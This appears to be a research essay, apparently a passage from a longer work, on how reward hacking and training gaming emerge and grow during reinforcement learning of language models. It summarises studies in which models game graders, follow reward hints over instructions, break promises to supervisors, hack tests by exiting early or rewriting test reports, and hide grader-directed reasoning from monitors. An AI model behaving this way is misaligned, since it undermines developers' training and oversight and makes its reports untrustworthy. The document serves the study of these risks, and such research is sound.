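A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8. At 1% the log-odds are −4.6, and at 50% they are zero. The behaviour therefore takes (13.8 − 4.6)/0.05, or about 184 steps, to reach 1%, and about 276 steps to reach half of all rollouts:

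| Step | Share of rollouts that game | Expected number in a batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.015% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 88 |
| 300 | 77% | 3,137 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 4,088 |

The log-odds of gaming rise by the same amount at every step, but the growth could look like a sudden change between steps 200 and 300. A developer who tested the model on 100 prompts every 100 steps would probably see no gaming at steps 0 and 100, about two cases at step 200, and about 77 at step 300. At step 100, the developer would need about 6,700 test rollouts to expect one case.

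The table assumes the average gain at every step, which would require far more rollouts than real batches contain. With 4,096 rollouts a step, a one-in-a-million behaviour first appears after 244 steps on average, and nothing reinforces it directly before then. About one run in ten would sample the behaviour within 26 steps, and one in ten would still not have sampled it after 562. Two runs from the same base model could therefore start gaming hundreds of steps apart. If gaming was already common in the base model, it should begin to grow at about the same time in every run, so repeated runs would help show whether it was rare or common at the start.

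Updates from other rollouts could, as a side effect, make gaming appear sooner. If they raised the log-odds of gaming by 0.05 a step from the beginning, the expected number of appearances would reach one after about 52 steps.

However, assuming a constant gain overstates how fast a rare behaviour grows, because ordinary policy gradient gives little reinforcement to behaviour that the policy seldom samples. If the two alternatives had separate logits and nothing else in common, the rise from one in a million to half would take about 10 million steps instead of 276. Growth in a network should be much faster than in this separate-logit case, because one success can raise the probability of many related texts at once. It would probably also accelerate as successes became more frequent, which would make the change look even more abrupt.

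Task difficulty also affects the timing. Suppose a hack always passes the tests and the learning rate is still 0.1. If honest work passes 95% of the time, the hack's pass rate is only 0.05 higher, and it takes about 2,760 steps to go from one in a million to half. If honest work passes 5% of the time, the hack takes about 145 steps. Gaming that earns almost nothing extra on easy tasks can therefore spread quickly when developers move to harder ones.

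### Reasoning about graders in a production run

The best evidence about timing comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor. This includes training gaming, but also reasoning that doesn't affect what the model does.

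During training that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test rollouts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capabilities tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

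At 2%, this kind of reasoning was already far too common to take long to appear. The measurements cover only part of the training, so they don't show whether the base model reasoned this way or an earlier stage introduced it.

Reasoning about the grader also became more common while the rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. If selection drove the increase, the extra reward must have come mostly from something other than hacking. A model that thinks about hidden tests may write more careful code and earn more reward honestly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming helps models earn reward in many settings, so large amounts of reinforcement learning may tend to select for it.

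*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* isolates the choice between instructions and reward. The prompt contains an instruction and, in a field labelled as reward, a hint that a different answer, an odd number, will score better. A late checkpoint from the same kind of capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

During training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". It wasn't following just any hint in the prompt, because it ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss". The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, after decoding it by reasoning alone. It still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt called doing so misaligned or warned that a person would review the reasoning. In some of those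 cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

The task is artificial, and the author cautions that it measures a bias towards one reading of a confusing prompt. But the author also thinks it was much more feasible than expected for a model of this level, probably from late 2024, to "explore into strategies and motivations for training gaming" by the time alignment training began. The author doubts that this model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since it could not handle long tasks.

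One reader asked whether safety training explained the lower rate in the released o3, and suggested that such training might undo or just mask a drive towards reward. The author agreed, and added that the drive was "definitely not completely undone". A second reader argued that a schemer would avoid such an obvious hack because it would expose the model, so the behaviour looked more like valuing reward for its own sake. The author replied that nobody had yet trained the model to appear aligned, so it had little reason to think the hack would work against it. A model with a long-term goal might also have learned to chase reward as a habit, without thinking about the goal each time. The second reader still thought the hack was a bad idea for a coherent schemer.

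This dispute is about the model's motive and affects the timing less. Whatever the motive, the model had learned to put reward hints above instructions before alignment training could act on the behaviour. The objection does limit what we can conclude about scheming from the result, because gaming for the score could appear first and scheming much later, or never.

### Measuring whether the reasoning changes behaviour

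Whether a model mentions a grader does not establish whether thoughts about the grader affect its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. A difference in behaviour between the copies shows whether the grader or the leadership has more influence on the model.

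In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to complete a coding task. An early checkpoint from o3's capabilities training broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

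The late checkpoint might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style and varied whose preferences the documents described. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, though the growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the documents put two of these others in conflict, their relative influence changed comparatively little.

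Behaviour aimed at the grader was already common at the early checkpoint. In tests designed to bring it out, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. This fits growth from an existing behaviour better than a sudden first appearance. But all the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the method cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

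Højmark and colleagues also found that simple hacks might lead to training gaming. They tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, which the models had learned to pass by editing the test files. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's coding preferences and someone else's, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so training on a narrow hack had apparently made these models more responsive to graders in general. A hack that a model repeats without much thought could therefore supply the variation for training gaming as a side effect.

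Much training gaming may not appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a study of an earlier or parallel version of the model in coding environments. Researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, and looked for signs that the model was aware of a grader. In most cases the model passively expected to be graded, but in some it seemed to be choosing actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds of awareness increased during training, the passive kind more so, mainly in environments that Anthropic considered easier to exploit. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases.

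The translation tool can invent content, although its output broadly matched a separate measurement of internal activity. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of grader awareness, they saw mainly superficial changes, such as fewer remarks drawing attention to the model's own good conduct, and no large increase in misaligned behaviour. The study therefore gives little sign of dangerous gaming, but it suggests that gaming could become common in training well before anyone found it by reading transcripts.

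### Hacks that researchers supplied

Other experiments tell the model about hacks instead of waiting for it to discover them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in Anthropic's own coding environments, which they had left open to known hacks. They described the hacks either in documents used at an earlier stage of training or in the prompt. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

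Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used DAPO to train two sizes of Olmo and two of GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming tasks that allowed three hacks. A program could exit before the tests ran, make every comparison return "equal", or change the test report to show that everything had passed.

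When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. The description made the hacks available immediately, and they still appeared in rollouts despite the request.

Documents alone had a weaker effect. Golechha and colleagues trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks. Before reinforcement learning, and with no description in the prompt, these models hacked at a very low rate, while models without the documents never did. Reinforcement learning then turned the low rate into reliable hacking in both Olmo models, in each of two runs, but in neither GPT-OSS model. With both the documents and descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to hack.

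The GPT-OSS result looks like the case in which a behaviour appears only once it has a better source, since the same models learned to hack as soon as the prompt gave them the idea. But these models also differed from the Olmo models in other ways, because OpenAI had already trained them to reason and follow instructions. Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks in the comparison runs, so the experiments don't show whether a model without documents or descriptions would have found the hacks by itself, or how long it would have taken.

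Two changes made hacking more consistent, and both fit the calculations above. One was using harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%. Honest attempts then received little reward on average, so a hack scored much higher by comparison. The other was encouraging exploration in the models that had only the documents, by raising the upper clipping limit and sampling more rollouts for each prompt.

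These experiments measure reward hacking, which is only indirect evidence about training gaming. When training penalised moving away from the starting model, some models wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then submitted a hack. Such a model might be concealing its reasoning, or repeating a memorised trick without reasoning about the reward. Effects on other behaviour varied. One Olmo model tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but rates of misalignment were much lower in most other tests.

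In several long runs, hacking also disappeared and came back. Reward fell to near zero after the model had learned to hack, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a hack is gone because it has stopped appearing.

Ordinary text about AI could supply the same kind of variation. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, the share of responses with reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Documents that described Claude as never hacking also raised the share, to 2.2%, probably because some of them discussed how to maximise reward.

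Training on the documents about hacking also made rarer behaviour more frequent. After a short stage of training that rewarded only the format of answers, a smaller model trained on those documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. In a batch of 4,096 rollouts, the first model would make about four attempts and the second about one. Only the first model ever succeeded, in 0.03% of tasks, so only it produced successful hacks that training could reinforce.

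More realistic training afterwards removed most of the harmful behaviour. But in a further experiment, Hu and colleagues used supervised training to leave models with very little reasoning about reward, then applied reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. The models previously trained on text about hacking showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. The nearest biological parallel, again an inference, is a hidden variant that selection can act on once conditions change. These experiments used an unusually large amount of text on one subject, so a few articles in a normal training set would probably have a much smaller effect.

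### Goals that precede gaming and goals created for it

The experiments on graders can't show why a model games its training, but the reason affects when gaming could begin. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode and leads to scheming. An episode is the period within which the consequences of a model's actions affect how training rewards or punishes them.

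In one account, a model develops its goal before it starts gaming training. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins, and it develops the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. While the model knows nothing about training, this goal may earn as much reward as the intended one. Once it understands its situation, it may conclude that scoring well now and avoiding modification will get it more coins in the long run. The goal could also form after the model understands training, for example when it reflects on a jumble of learned impulses and settles on a more coherent aim.

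In the other account, training creates the goal because the goal leads to gaming. A model that understands its situation might have a short-term goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, that earns less than the maximum reward. Extending that goal into the distant future would give the model a reason to try to score well in training, which would raise its reward. Gradient descent might therefore make the goal longer-term.

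Carlsmith doubts this second account mainly because gradient descent works by small steps. Each step has to raise reward by itself, and a slightly longer-lasting curiosity might not produce any gaming. He compares the process to trying to turn someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in their brain. But he does not rule the account out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, as the evolution of the eye has shown.

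The results on sampling strengthen this doubt. If no sampled rollout involves gaming, the rewards don't favour a goal that would produce it. For a goal to develop because it leads to gaming, slight variations in the current policy's goal must already make some sampled rollouts game more and earn more reward. Without such variation, side effects of training could still move the goal towards gaming, but only by coincidence.

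If a goal arises before gaming does, training can reinforce it for the ordinary success it brings, without any rollouts that game training. The goal still has to arise and survive, and Carlsmith considers its origin one of the weaker parts of the argument. Training also penalizes the goal whenever it leads the model to give up immediate reward for later gains. Before the model understands training, developers can deliberately set up such choices and train the goal away. Once it understands training, the model may pass these tests because it is gaming them.

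The two accounts also predict different growth curves for gaming. If a widely shared goal is already in place, one new realisation could change the reasoning in many rollouts at once, so gaming might become common without first spreading from a single example. If training has to build the goal, gaming should grow through intermediate stages that a sufficiently large test could detect. Carlsmith also describes a mixed case, in which one of many drives starts to produce some gaming and gradient descent gradually gives that drive more influence. Once the drive appears in sampled rollouts, the growth example applies to this case too.

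Training gaming needs no goal beyond the episode, and the o3 results are also compatible with a model that simply values the score.

### What preserving entropy does to gaming

Methods that preserve entropy lower the risk of gaming by keeping honest alternatives available, but they also raise it by keeping rare forms of gaming available. None of the work on these methods tested which effect is larger, so what follows is inference.

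The experiments by Golechha and colleagues come closest to showing the harmful side. Models that had only read about the hacks learned to use them after the researchers raised the upper clipping limit, a standard remedy for entropy collapse, and sampled more rollouts per prompt. The researchers made both changes together and did not report how much each contributed.

Preserving variety could keep honest work common enough to recover after gaming has spread. In the growth example, honest work still accounts for 23% of rollouts at step 300, but only about one in 11 million at step 600. If developers repair the scoring at step 300, training has plenty of honest rollouts to reinforce. If they wait until step 600, the honest strategy is effectively lost, because a batch of 4,096 rollouts would contain an honest one only about once in 2,600 steps.

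A weak entropy bonus would do little to protect honest work if gaming earned much more reward. Entropy methods protect honest work best when the two rewards are nearly equal, which is also when training favors gaming least. When the gap is large, fixing the reward matters more than the level of entropy.

Preserving particular strategies might be safer than preserving variety in general. Mesh Learning balances a list of described methods, so developers could list several honest ones and leave out any that exploit the scoring. This approach would fail if the model wrote the same hack under every description. It would also depend on the model trying the listed methods, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models trained to under-explore could resist reinforcement learning.

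Alignment training, which usually comes later, has to work with the variation that earlier stages leave behind. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late capabilities checkpoint with the released o3. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a third test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The large drop in the records test could mean that the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. If it had only stopped writing them down, the variation would still be there for later training to select.
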